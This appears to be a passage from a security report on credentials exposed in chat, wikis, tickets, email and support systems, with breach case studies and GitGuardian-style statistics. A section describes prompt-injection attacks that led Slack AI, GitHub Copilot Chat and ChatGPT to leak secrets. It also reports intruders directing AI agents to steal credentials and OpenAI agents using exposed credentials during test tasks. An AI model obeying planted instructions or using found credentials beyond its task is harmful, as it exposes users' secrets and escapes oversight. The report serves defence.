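The intruder then created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and later installed software on the Atlassian server for continued access. Using a third missed credential, the intruder entered the source code system, viewed 120 of its 11,904 repositories and copied 76 of those 120 to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies left its network but assumed they had. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in service.

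Prince and colleagues do not report that the intruder used any credential from the wiki or the tickets. The intruder opened everything with credentials stolen beforehand or with the access those credentials gave. On the public evidence, the intruder read the pages only for information, though the choice of pages suggests an attempt to gain more access.

The intrusion lasted ten days, from 14 to 24 November. On the tenth day, the intruder added the service account to a group of administrators, and an automatic alert followed two minutes later. The intruder had first entered the wiki eight days earlier, but the company mentions no alert triggered by anything the intruder read.

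Cloudflare then had to assume that the intruder could use what it had read to return. The company rotated all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of tampering. Staff searched tickets for leftover secrets and deleted all recordings of browser traffic from the wiki in case they contained tokens. The work was the company's highest priority for over a month. The security company CrowdStrike made its own assessment and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, which supports Cloudflare's account.

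### Email: Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Email seems more private than a wiki because only the sender and recipients get a message. This makes people more likely to send secrets by email, especially to other companies, with which they share no vault.

Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that works for the Russian state, had been reading some of its staff's email. The group took over an old test account by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The account's permissions let the group read a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The group copied some emails and attachments. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and says it began in late November 2023.

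At first the group seemed to be looking for information about itself, and Microsoft had no evidence that it had reached source code or customers' systems. By March, however, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to gain further access and had entered some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use several types of secrets it had found, some of which customers and Microsoft had emailed each other.

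Of the cases here, this comes closest to a confirmed example of intruders using found credentials to enter further systems, but Microsoft does not explicitly confirm it. Microsoft links the access to "information" from the email and says only that the group was "attempting" to use the secrets. CIO Dive instead attributes the entry into the repositories to password spraying, which Microsoft says rose as much as tenfold in February. A US emergency directive, which CSIAC's *ED 24-02* reproduces, links the secrets to access more directly. It says the group was using login details from the email "to gain or attempt to gain" access to customers' systems. No public statement names a secret and the system it opened. Some of the secrets probably did work, given how many systems the group was trying and how much effort it was putting in.

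The attack continued after the group lost access to the mailboxes, because the group already had the email. Microsoft had to search the stolen messages for secrets and warn each customer while the group searched the same messages. In March, two months after the discovery, Microsoft still called the attack ongoing. US federal agencies were among the victims. CIO Dive reports that the group obtained some of their credentials from data Microsoft had exchanged with CISA.

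### Support cases and consulting documents

A software company's support system collects its customers' secrets as well as its own. In August 2025 an intruder exploited this to collect text from hundreds of companies at once. The companies kept their support cases in Salesforce, a customer-records service, and had connected it to Drift, a website chatbot made by Salesloft. The intruder broke into Salesloft and took the tokens that Drift used to reach its customers' Salesforce data.

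*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, describes a campaign that ran from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. Google judges that its main purpose was to harvest credentials. The intruder exported large volumes of Salesforce data, then searched it for secrets, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The intruder also used stolen tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

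Cloudflare was again among the victims. On 12 August the intruder used the stolen credential to enter Cloudflare's Salesforce system, and over the following days counted the records and studied how the support team worked. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the support cases, without attachments, in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare did not learn of the intrusion until 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft reported it, but was able to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

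When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of the tokens it issues to customers for controlling their accounts. It rotated them all and saw no suspicious activity connected to them. The intruder had already tested a Cloudflare customer's token on 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, but it was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where that token came from, but suggests it may have come from another victim of the same campaign.

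Consultants' files can be even more useful, because consultants write down how their clients' networks are set up. In October 2025 Red Hat, an American software company, said that an intruder had copied data from a GitLab server where its consulting staff shared project specifications, sample code and internal messages about clients' projects. In its first statement, Red Hat did not explain how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted, and did not mention stolen credentials.

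A *Cybersecurity Alert* to US brokerage firms from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, gives a worse picture. It says the breach exposed about 800 reports on clients, with details of their networks and authentication tokens, and gives a total of 570 gigabytes from more than 28,000 repositories. Techzine's *What we know so far about Red Hat's GitLab instance breach* gives the same totals and attributes them to the hackers, who call themselves Crimson Collective. The alert doesn't indicate whether FINRA checked these figures. FINRA adds that a material number of its members' suppliers appeared to be affected. Neither Red Hat nor FINRA reports that anybody used a token from the documents to enter a client's network.

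### Whether the found credentials worked

Midnight Blizzard tried secrets from stolen email and got into further systems, likely with the help of some of those secrets. For Lapsus$, the Board concludes in general terms that the groups it studied found and exploited credentials. Its best-known specific example, the script in the Uber breach, was on a network share. The Twitter claim is second-hand. Intruders read or copied text at Cloudflare in 2023, in the Drift campaign and at Red Hat, but the published reports do not show that they used a credential from that text to get into anything.

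That is weak evidence that none of them did. When an intruder steals a supplier's support cases, any later misuse happens at the customers, and a customer who sees a valid login has little reason to connect it with a two-year-old ticket. Cloudflare's finding about the 104 tokens is stronger than most, because it issued those tokens and could see how people used them. But its search was designed to find Cloudflare's own secrets. If a customer had pasted an AWS key into a support case, Cloudflare could not have seen whether somebody used it.

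*Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in late 2026 an attacker using AI agents got into the systems and internal tools of Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. The attack exposed password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) and live tokens for all of the company's users. The article does not trace any of these to chat, tickets or a wiki, so it doesn't give enough detail to count the breach as an example of theft from those places. Tokens for every user more likely came from the systems that handle logins, which would make this a different kind of theft.

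### How the tools compare

Settings differ between products and between companies, so the table describes common arrangements.

| Tool | Who can read it | How long text stays | How an intruder can search it | What the records may show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | All staff in open channels, members only in private ones | Often years, unless the company sets a limit | One search across every channel the account can open | Bulk exports and unusual access by programs, if the company collects the logs |
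| Wiki | Most staff | Until somebody deletes the page; old versions often remain | One search across most of the company's written knowledge | Individual pages opened, as at Cloudflare |
| Tickets | A team, or all staff | Usually long after the ticket closes | By subject, system or person | Individual tickets opened, as at Cloudflare |
| Email | Sender and recipients, plus any account with rights over the mailbox | Often years | One mailbox at a time, or many with administrative rights | Which mailboxes an intruder entered, and sometimes which messages |
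| Support cases | Support and sales staff, plus connected programs | Usually long after the case closes | Inside the tool, or in a copy after a bulk export | Logins and exports, but not searches of the copy |
| Consulting documents | The project team, sometimes all consultants | Often long after the project ends | Inside the tool, or in a copy | Repositories opened or copied |

An intruder with an account like Marta's can find the most in the wiki and the open chat channels, because the account already has access to them. Her mailbox holds only her own correspondence. Email becomes more dangerous when an account has rights over other people's mailboxes, as the forgotten test account at Microsoft did. Chat has a similar weakness, because administrators' tools for legal searches and exports can also reach private messages.

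Deleting a secret also works differently in each tool. If Marta's colleague deletes the payroll password from the chat channel the next morning, it may disappear for ordinary readers. If she edits it out of a wiki page, anybody who can open the page's history may still see it. If she emailed it, each recipient has a copy that she can't delete. In all three cases the company still has to rotate the password.

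Logs are most useful while the intruder is still reading inside the tool. In 2023 Cloudflare could list the pages and tickets an intruder had opened and judge from them what the intruder was looking for. In 2025 its logs showed an intruder copying out the text of its support cases in three minutes. Any search for secrets after that took place on the intruder's own machines, where Cloudflare had no logs.

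## AI assistants and AI agents that search for credentials

The search box in a chat or wiki tool matches the words typed into it and covers one tool at a time. But many companies have connected an AI assistant to their chat, wiki, code and files, so an intruder who controls an employee's assistant account may be able to ask it questions about all of them at once. Some intruders also use their own AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, to break in and to sort the credentials they steal. The evidence about connected assistants comes mostly from security researchers' tests, while the evidence about intruders' agents comes from real attacks, though mostly on servers.

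### How a connected assistant finds things

A connector links an assistant to another service, such as Slack, Google Drive or the code-hosting service GitHub. Suppose Marta connects her company's new assistant to her chat and files. She logs in to each service once and approves the connection, and the assistant can then use a token to fetch her messages and documents.

An AI assistant normally inherits its user's permissions, so it can read only what that user can read. This is a sensible design, but the assistant also inherits every mistake in those permissions. For example, if an old folder is open to all staff, every employee's assistant can read it.

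Some assistants pass a question to each service's own search. Others use an index that software builds in advance by splitting each document into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers. When Marta asks a question, the software converts it the same way, picks the passages with the closest numbers, leaves out those she isn't allowed to read, and gives the rest to a language model, which writes the answer. A passage can match without sharing any words with the question, so if she asks where last year's salary figures are, the answer may draw on a page called "Month-end, old process" that has the payroll database password in its fourth paragraph.

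All 900 people at the company could already read Tomás's maintenance scripts in the "Projects" share, but the company was relying on the fact that hardly anybody knew the folder existed. If the company adds that share to its AI assistant's index, anyone who asks the assistant about the old server move may get one of his scripts in reply, including its password, even though no permissions have changed.

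An intruder gains more from this than an employee does. Lapsus$ had to search its victims' collaboration tools one at a time. With a connected assistant, the group could search them all by asking one question in plain English, without knowing the company's names for its systems. Cyber Security News (2026), describing research by the security company Zenity Labs, reports that someone who took over a Claude account might also get the user's chat history and uploaded files, as well as connected services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub. That history may contain a password, for example in a failing script that an engineer pasted in.

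### What researchers got assistants to reveal

In May 2025 Pen Test Partners, a British company that clients hire to break into their networks, described a job in which its testers found a file of passwords on a client's SharePoint site. The site blocked them from viewing the file in the browser, so they asked its Copilot agent, Microsoft's assistant, for the contents, and the agent printed the passwords. These opened an encrypted spreadsheet stored nearby. The agent had returned text that a setting was supposed to withhold, which goes beyond making a readable file easier to find. The testers also noted that files they read through the agent did not appear among the account's recently opened files, where an employee might have noticed them.

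That test involved one client, and the testers already controlled an account there. In other demonstrations, the attacker didn't need access to the secret, only a way to put text where the assistant would read it. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it has fetched as one body of text, and can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

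PromptArmor, another security company, demonstrated this with Slack AI in August 2024. An attacker with an account in a company's Slack could plant instructions in a public channel. When a colleague later asked Slack AI about a key stored in a private channel, the assistant could follow those instructions and put the key into a link that would send it to the attacker if the colleague clicked it. Slack at first replied that every member is supposed to be able to search public channels, which was true but did not address the assistant following instructions it found there. Salesforce, which owns Slack, later fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to access customers' data.

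CamoLeak, which Legit Security published in October 2025, was a flaw similar to Slack AI's in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. An attacker could hide instructions in a proposed code change. If a developer asked the assistant about the change, it could search the developer's private code for secrets such as cloud keys and send them to the attacker through image addresses. GitHub had closed this route in August by stopping the assistant from displaying images.

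Planting text in email is easier still, because an outsider needs only an address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a malicious email that took effect when its recipient asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail. ChatGPT read the inbox, followed the instructions in the email and sent private data out through OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring traffic leaving its own network would have had little chance of seeing this, because the data never passed through that network.

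These findings all come from companies that sell security services, which have an interest in alarming results. They are also demonstrations, and none describes a criminal stealing a victim's secret this way. But they do show that reviewing what an attacker's own account can read is no longer enough, because the attack in the Slack case worked even though the attacker could not open the private channel.

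In June 2026, OpenAI began offering an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT. The Hacker News reports that it limits the assistant's requests to outside services and removes some useful features. This makes it harder for an attacker to use planted text to send data out. It does little against an intruder who has logged in as Marta, because the assistant's answer appears on the intruder's own screen.

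### Hacktron and the OpenAI employees' accounts

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, as they describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They began examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum on 23 July, and by the early morning of 25 July they controlled the forum through a flaw in how it processed uploaded images. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help find a way in. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let the researchers get from the forum into the ChatGPT accounts of people who did so, and into their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

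Some of the employees had connected Codex to GitHub. The researchers used one employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed change that others can review before accepting) in OpenAI's main internal code repository. They chose this proof to demonstrate their access without reading anything sensitive, and they stopped testing about two hours after they had begun on the employees' accounts.

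The pull request shows that control of an assistant account was enough to act inside a private repository, not just read it. rootxharsh and colleagues document access only to GitHub, but they write that what they could "theoretically access" was huge and included Slack and email, because people can connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex. That inference is reasonable, since the same takeover would have worked on any connector the employee had approved. However, they do not report opening anybody's Slack or mailbox, and the existence of a connector does not mean that these employees had used it. They also do not report finding or using a credential in the code.

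OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of the incident. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Revoking them was necessary because a stolen session can keep working after the company fixes the flaw that exposed it. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty and specified that this was for the flaw on its own side, because its bounty rules excluded testing of the forum. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* adds that the researchers obtained data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. That is compatible with their claim to have avoided sensitive material, since they had to know which repository they were in.

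The usual protections for chat or code would have helped little here. The employees' GitHub accounts may have had strong second factors, but the employees had already passed those checks when they approved the connection. Codex logs in to repositories with short-lived tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), which covers a separate flaw that could have exposed them. A short life limits what a thief can do with a copied token, but it helps less against someone who controls the Codex account and can presumably start another task to have Codex fetch a new one.

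Criminals already target these accounts. In June 2026 The Hacker News reported that the makers of codexui-android, a working add-on for Codex with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had altered it to copy each user's Codex login token to their own server. The add-on had done this for about a month. The download figure doesn't measure the number of victims, and nobody has published what the thieves did with the tokens. An assistant's token gives a thief access to whatever its owner has connected to the assistant.

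### What a language model recognises that a pattern misses

An intruder who copies a company's text can search it without the company's AI assistant. The older method is pattern matching, in which software looks for strings of a particular form. It works very well on secrets with a fixed format. For example, many cloud providers start all their keys with the same few characters and make them the same length, so a program can find them in a million messages quickly and with few mistakes.

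People's passwords have no such form. Software can look for the word "password" and take whatever follows, but this also flags messages from people who have forgotten theirs, and misses passwords that people refer to as "login" or just "it".

Suppose an employee writes in chat, "Payroll is the same as the old server, but with this year on the end." A pattern search would miss this message because it doesn't contain the password itself. A language model can recognise that the message describes a password, find the earlier message about the old server, and combine the two. It can also connect a question ("what's the admin login for test?") with a reply two minutes later that is just a single odd word. Models that accept images can read passwords in screenshots.

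A model can also help an intruder judge how useful a secret is. The messages around it may show which system it opens, whether that system holds anything important, and whether someone later said they had changed it. With thousands of candidates, a model may save the intruder more time in sorting secrets than in finding them.

Reading messages with a model costs more per message than matching patterns, and models make mistakes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that Claude had sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Models have improved a good deal since then, and an intruder can check a credential by trying it. But failed logins may appear in the company's records, so a model's mistakes can make the intruder easier to notice.

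### How intruders have used AI on credentials so far

The November 2025 case is the clearest example of a model sorting stolen credentials during a break-in. According to Anthropic, Claude collected credentials from victims' internal services and configuration files, tried them on other systems, and determined which systems each one opened. It also sorted the contents of stolen databases by their value to the spies. Humans approved the main steps. Anthropic does not mention any credentials taken from chat or a wiki.

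Other reports that people cite as evidence of AI-assisted credential theft describe different uses of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concerns accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, that tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware, including programs that steal credentials. In that case, the model helped to write a tool but did not read anyone's messages. Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* reports Anthropic's finding from August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to research, break into and extort at least 17 organisations. The article shows how much of an attack one person could automate, but not how the criminal sorted credentials.

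In November 2025, Google described a malicious program it calls QUIETVAULT, which stole programmers' access tokens and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets there. Its makers therefore did not need to supply their own model. This is the same kind of search an intruder might run on a wiki, applied to the files on one developer's computer.

VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that in 2026 OpenAnalysis, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 sessions of Claude and Codex agents from a server that an intruder had been using. The intruder had phrased the requests to look like authorised security testing, and the agents' work included stealing credentials and copying out data. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* calls the intruder an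 amateur who left nearly all of the work to the agents. If so, harder methods of lateral movement now require less skill from the intruder, and reading a colleague's notes may lose some of its relative appeal.

Some agents that search for credentials are not run by criminals. OpenAI says that in July 2026 its agents, while trying to solve test tasks, found credentials that people had exposed on the public internet and used some of them to get into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

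The largest campaign is React2Keys, which the security company CloudSEK disclosed on 30 November 2026. It ran from 9 to 19 November, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. The attackers used React2Shell, a flaw in common software for building websites. The flaw lets an outsider run programs on the server. The attackers found targets by watching public records of new website certificates, and could queue a new site within minutes. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports a total of more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, which Trent describes as individual servers, and links the attack to more than 400 organisations.

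These numbers have better support than most such estimates because CloudSEK recovered the attackers' own material. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) says that this included a log of stolen data 1.9 million lines long. The log also shows where the attackers used AI. Their software found secrets by reading the servers' settings, credential files and cluster tokens, and comparing the settings with known credential patterns. Ordinary pattern matching suited this task because a server's settings are orderly and most of the keys in them have a fixed form. Trent reports that the attackers then used AI services to check and rank the stolen secrets. Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026) likewise describes attackers who validated and stockpiled high-value credentials.

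React2Keys shows AI-assisted sorting of secrets on a large scale, but those secrets came from servers. None of these cases documents an intruder using a model to read a stolen chat archive or wiki, though it would be surprising if nobody had done it. The intruder in the Drift campaign searched stolen support cases for secrets, which is work that models are good at, but Google did not say that the intruder used one.

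An intruder's use of an AI model to search stolen text for credentials would be hard to observe. AI developers can report only on how people use the developers' own services. An intruder can run an openly available model on a private machine with a copy of the stolen text, and neither the victim nor any AI company would have a record of the search. The absence of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare.

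### Defenders can read the same text first

A company can use a model to search its own chat and wiki for credentials before an intruder does, and it has some advantages over the intruder. The company can search all the text, including private channels that a single stolen account could not open, and it can take weeks without worrying about setting off an alarm. Its staff know which system a vague message refers to, and they can rotate any password they find.

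A modest version needs no new software. If Marta's company has a connected assistant, its security team can log in with an ordinary employee's rights and ask the assistant for what an intruder would want. Anything the assistant returns is available to 900 people. The team can then rotate the passwords, correct the permissions and, until that is done, take the worst folders out of the index. Removing a folder from the index is only a temporary measure, because it just makes the contents hard to find again.

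A full search is riskier and takes more work. The program needs an account that can read everything, and an intruder who took over that account would have the same access. The program's list of findings would also be very useful to an intruder. Employees may reasonably object to a program reading their private messages, and if an outside provider runs the model, the company has to send the provider its secrets in order to find them. Someone then has to work out who owns each password and what will break when it changes, and a model can find passwords much faster than people can do this work.

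The defenders' head start also doesn't protect text that intruders have already copied. An intruder who copied a company's support cases in 2025 can search them again with each better model, and may find a password in a sentence that an earlier search missed. Cloudflare's search for its own tokens would not have caught such a sentence, so a customer who had described a password in words would have had to remember doing so.

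## How often secrets are found outside code

Companies have little evidence for estimating how many passwords they will find in their own chat and tickets. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell secret scanners, which are programs that search text for strings that look like secrets. These vendors can see inside their customers' private tools, which academic researchers rarely can, but they also benefit if the problem looks large. Their figures measure different things, so two percentages that seem to disagree may both be right.

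### Incidents at GitGuardian's customers

The scanning company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub and the private code and collaboration tools of its paying customers. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026), 68% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025 arose only in code, 28% arose only outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and 4% involved secrets that appeared in both.

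An incident here is one secret that somebody has to deal with, however many copies exist, so forty people forwarding the same payroll password counts as one incident. The 28% is therefore a share of the secrets found and doesn't measure how many messages contain one. A company could have 28% of its incidents in chat and still have only one secret in every million messages.

The figure also depends on what customers let the scanner read, because it can't detect incidents elsewhere if a customer connects only its code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) notes that the company's count for collaboration tools grew quickly as customers extended scanning to them. The share can therefore rise even if nobody becomes more careless. GitGuardian doesn't state how many of the customers behind the 28% had connected a chat or ticket tool. If many had not, the share at a company that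 scans everything would be higher.

People may have written some of these secrets before 2025. The scanner can scan existing tickets and their histories, according to GitGuardian's Jira documentation, so a customer that connected Jira in 2025 may have had an incident that year over a password someone typed in 2019.

GitGuardian thinks the overlap is small because companies often use a vault to keep secrets out of code, while their staff share the same secrets in chat. That may be right, but code and chat may also contain different secrets, with programs' keys in code and people's passwords for test servers in chat. A scanner that read only code would have missed more than a quarter of these incidents.

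The incidents outside code also looked more serious. GitGuardian gives each secret a risk score from 0 to 100 and calls it critical at 85 or above. It rated 56.7% of the incidents found only outside code as critical, against 43.7% of those found only in code. The report's summary mistakenly describes the outside group as "13% more likely" to be critical. The gap is 13 percentage points, which makes the outside group about 30% more likely to get that rating (56.7 / 43.7 ≈ 1.30). Combined with the shares above, these rates mean that tools outside code accounted for about 35% of the critical incidents found either only in code or only outside it.

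GitGuardian attributes the gap to people sharing powerful credentials in chat during urgent repairs, whereas code reviews catch many of the worst leaks. However, GitGuardian also says it ranks incidents by risk partly according to where the secret was found. If its formula treats a chat message as riskier than a code file, the formula itself creates part of the gap, but GitGuardian hasn't published the weights.

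In the 2025 report, the serious share was 38% for collaboration tools and 31% for code. Both figures rose by more than ten points within a year, which looks more like a change in scoring than in people's behaviour. It is somewhat reassuring that the share was higher for collaboration tools both times.

GitGuardian also compared internal and public code repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. In 2025 it found at least one secret in 32.2% of its customers' internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the difference to developers wrongly assuming that nobody outside will see private code.

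That is probably part of the reason, but the two groups also differ in other ways. GitHub has tens of millions of active public repositories, and many of them never deal with secrets, as GitGuardian pointed out in 2025 when it made a similar comparison. GitHub also blocks some recognisable keys from public repositories for free, but charges for the same protection on private ones. So the sixfold difference doesn't mean people are six times as careless in private repositories. The 32.2% figure is more useful on its own, because it suggests that an intruder who can read a few dozen of a company's repositories will usually find a secret in some of them.

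### Rates for Slack, Confluence and Jira

A rate per channel or ticket is more helpful than a share of incidents for judging what a particular tool contains. In its 2025 report, GitGuardian found secrets in 2.4% of Slack channels, 0.5% of Confluence spaces (sections of the wiki, such as one department's pages) and 6.1% of Jira tickets. The average customer had 1,500 channels and 400 spaces, so these rates imply that about 36 channels and two spaces had at least one secret each.

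The rates can't be used to rank the tools, though GitGuardian does so when it calls Jira the worst. A ticket may be a few paragraphs long, while a channel can hold years of conversation and a space thousands of pages, so channels and spaces have more chances to contain a secret. If Confluence's rate is 0.5% per space, its rate per page must be far lower, unless the secrets are packed into a few spaces. A channel with one secret also counts the same as a channel with fifty, and GitGuardian says channels often have several.

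GitGuardian does not separate open channels from private ones, so its figures don't show how many of the 36 channels an ordinary account can open. If most of these secrets are in small private channels, an account like Marta's would reach few of them.

A bigger problem with the Jira figure is that it may not be a rate per ticket. The report's text gives it as one, and GitGuardian (2025) repeated this in its press release. A later GitGuardian post adds that many of the secrets still worked, but doesn't say how many. However, the report's list of average channels and spaces per customer gives 150 *projects* for Jira, and a project usually contains many tickets. The chart beside the list shows the share of "sources" with at least one incident, and in GitGuardian's documentation, a project is the unit that customers choose to monitor.

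If 6.1% is the share of projects, the average customer had about nine projects containing at least one secret, and the rate per ticket could be hundreds of times lower. The size of large ticket systems makes this reading more plausible. Cloudflare had about 2.06 million tickets when an intruder searched them in 2023, and a 6.1% rate would mean about 126,000 of them contained secrets. That is possible but hard to believe, especially since programs write many of the tickets at large companies.

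All three rates also exclude secrets the scanner misses, such as a password in a screenshot or one described in words. One edition of GitGuardian's documentation for Jira Cloud lists attachment scanning as not yet available. The true number was probably higher for customers whose attachments weren't scanned. False positives, which are strings that look like secrets but aren't, push the rates up. GitGuardian accepted a false-positive rate of about 20% for its generic detectors, which look for passwords and other secrets with no fixed format.

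### Entro, SharePoint and what counts as outside code

Two of GitGuardian's competitors have also published figures. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) found that 43% of exposed secrets were outside code in the first half of 2025. Legit Security's *2025 State of Application Risk* (2025) put the share at 36%. Each company defines "outside code" differently, so these figures and GitGuardian's 28% are not estimates of the same quantity.

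Entro counts the logs of automated build systems, which compile and test software and sometimes print a token by accident. According to Help Net Security's *Secrets are leaking everywhere, and bots are to blame* (2025), more than a quarter of the secrets in Entro's figure came from build systems, and only about 14% came from Slack, Jira, Confluence and Teams. GitGuardian's 28% is best compared with that 14%, which is half as large. The list of places outside source code in Legit Security's *Announcing the 2025 State of Application Risk Report* includes scripts and settings files, which GitGuardian would count as code if they were in a repository.

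Legit Security also found exposed secrets at every organisation it examined. This is less alarming than it sounds beside the 6.1% and 28% figures, because it counts whole organisations, and a company with a million files is included if just one of them exposes a secret.

*SecretPoint* (Alvas, 2025) reports that one in five exposed secrets came from SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents. Alvas is chief executive of Entro, whose researchers looked at thousands of secrets from SharePoint at dozens of large companies. More than half were in spreadsheets, and another 18% were in plain text, settings and certificate files.

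Alvas traces most of them to a backup feature in Microsoft's OneDrive, which can automatically copy the Desktop and Documents folders on an employee's computer to the cloud. In a business account, the copies are stored in SharePoint. Marta might keep a spreadsheet of passwords on her desktop and believe that it exists only on her laptop, when OneDrive has uploaded it to SharePoint without her deciding to upload or share it.

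Unlike passwords on a wiki page, files in a backed-up folder are normally closed to colleagues unless the owner shares them. An intruder with Marta's account would get her spreadsheet, but would need an administrator's account to collect everybody's. In Alvas's demonstration, an administrator takes access to the file. His figure is therefore a better guide to what an intruder could find after gaining higher privileges than to what they could reach from an ordinary user's account.

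The "one in five" figure is also hard to reconcile with Entro's other numbers. In its breakdown for the first half of 2025, code, build systems and chat or ticket tools account for at least 96% of the secrets, which leaves at most 4% for SharePoint. Alvas wrote in November and may have used later data, or counted only customers who had connected SharePoint, but he doesn't explain the difference. His account of how the files get there is convincing, but the figure is much less certain.

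These customers are not a random sample of companies. In *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure, and Shadow Access*, Cabra (2025) argues that Entro's customers already take the security of programs' accounts seriously, so other companies are likely to be worse. Cabra, who works in Entro's marketing, is writing about accounts with excessive rights, but the argument would also apply to exposed secrets, and it may be correct. However, companies also buy scanners because they write a lot of software or have just had a leak, and either would make customers worse than average. Nobody has published the data that would show which effect is larger.

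### Secrets in public issue reports

Academic researchers have no product to sell, but they can rarely read a company's tickets. The closest substitute is GitHub issues, where users of public software projects report bugs and ask for help. These resemble Jira tickets in form, and people paste the same kinds of logs and failing requests into them.

Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, collected 50,680 issue reports from about 27,000 projects. Software picked out 54,148 strings that might be secrets, and the researchers judged by reading that 5,881 of them, about 11%, were real. This isn't a rate for issue reports in general, because the researchers had searched for reports containing words such as "key" and "token".

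A smaller test in the same study comes closer to a general rate. In it, 30 of 1,489 issue reports from 178 projects contained a secret, or about 2%. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate for similar reports could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.9%. Ahmed and colleagues don't explain how they chose the reports, which average only eight per project even though some of the projects are large and well known. If they favoured reports with suspicious-looking strings, the general rate is lower than 2%.

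The researchers didn't try any of the secrets, for legal and ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many worked. They also warn that their results may not carry over to private systems such as Jira. People are likely to be more careful on public pages than when writing to colleagues, which suggests a higher rate of secrets inside companies. But many internal tickets are requests for a new laptop or a day off, and these are unlikely to contain a log.

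The same researchers surveyed 50 software workers, recruited mostly through their own contacts. None used an automated tool to look for secrets in issue reports. Of the 45 who gave a reason why people share secrets there, 20 cited a lack of awareness and 11 cited time pressure. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that the pressure on engineers that GitGuardian describes may be only part of the explanation.

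### How many of the secrets still work

Some of the strings a scanner finds are useless to an intruder because they were never secrets or have since been rotated. No published figure shows what share of the secrets in chat or tickets is valid, meaning that they still worked when tested.

The nearest measurement comes from GitGuardian's 2026 report. Its researchers looked for two kinds of server that companies run for their own use but had left open to the internet by mistake: GitLab servers, which store code, and Docker registries, which store images (packaged copies of programs with everything they need to run). They found about 80,000 secrets, of which about 10,000 were valid. Of the 57,000 secrets on GitLab servers, 12% were valid, compared with 15% of the 23,000 in Docker images.

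These averages combine types of secret with very different rates. On GitLab servers, 47% of cloud credentials worked, compared with 4% of credentials for databases and other data storage and 2% of those for code-hosting systems. In Docker images, the rates for the same types were 60%, 32% and 40%. GitGuardian interprets the difference to mean that secrets are more likely to work the closer they are to the systems a company runs, and those systems often run from images.

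A failed test doesn't prove that a secret no longer works. The researchers checked secrets "where possible" by trying them against known services. About 37,000 of the GitLab secrets were generic ones, such as passwords that don't show which system they open, and an outsider generally has nowhere to try those. They stay in the total but can hardly ever count as valid. If all the working secrets were among the 20,000 that clearly belonged to a particular service, the rate for that group was about 34%. A database may also refuse connections from outside the company, so a password that fails for a researcher could work for an intruder already on the network.

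A validity rate depends heavily on what the software flags. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million web pages for credentials to 14 services. They found roughly two million candidates, of which only 1,748 (0.09%) worked. But 1.9 million of the candidates came from a single pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matches many harmless identifiers on web pages. Most of the rest came from a similarly loose pattern for Cloudflare.

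Without those two services, about 1,600 of 7,500 candidates from the same web pages worked, or 21%. For Telegram, whose tokens have an unmistakable format, the rate was 85%. A validity rate from one scanner and one kind of place is therefore a poor guide to another, and a company needs to know which patterns produced the candidates to interpret a headline figure such as "0.09% valid" or "85% valid".

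### What an intruder might find in fifty tickets

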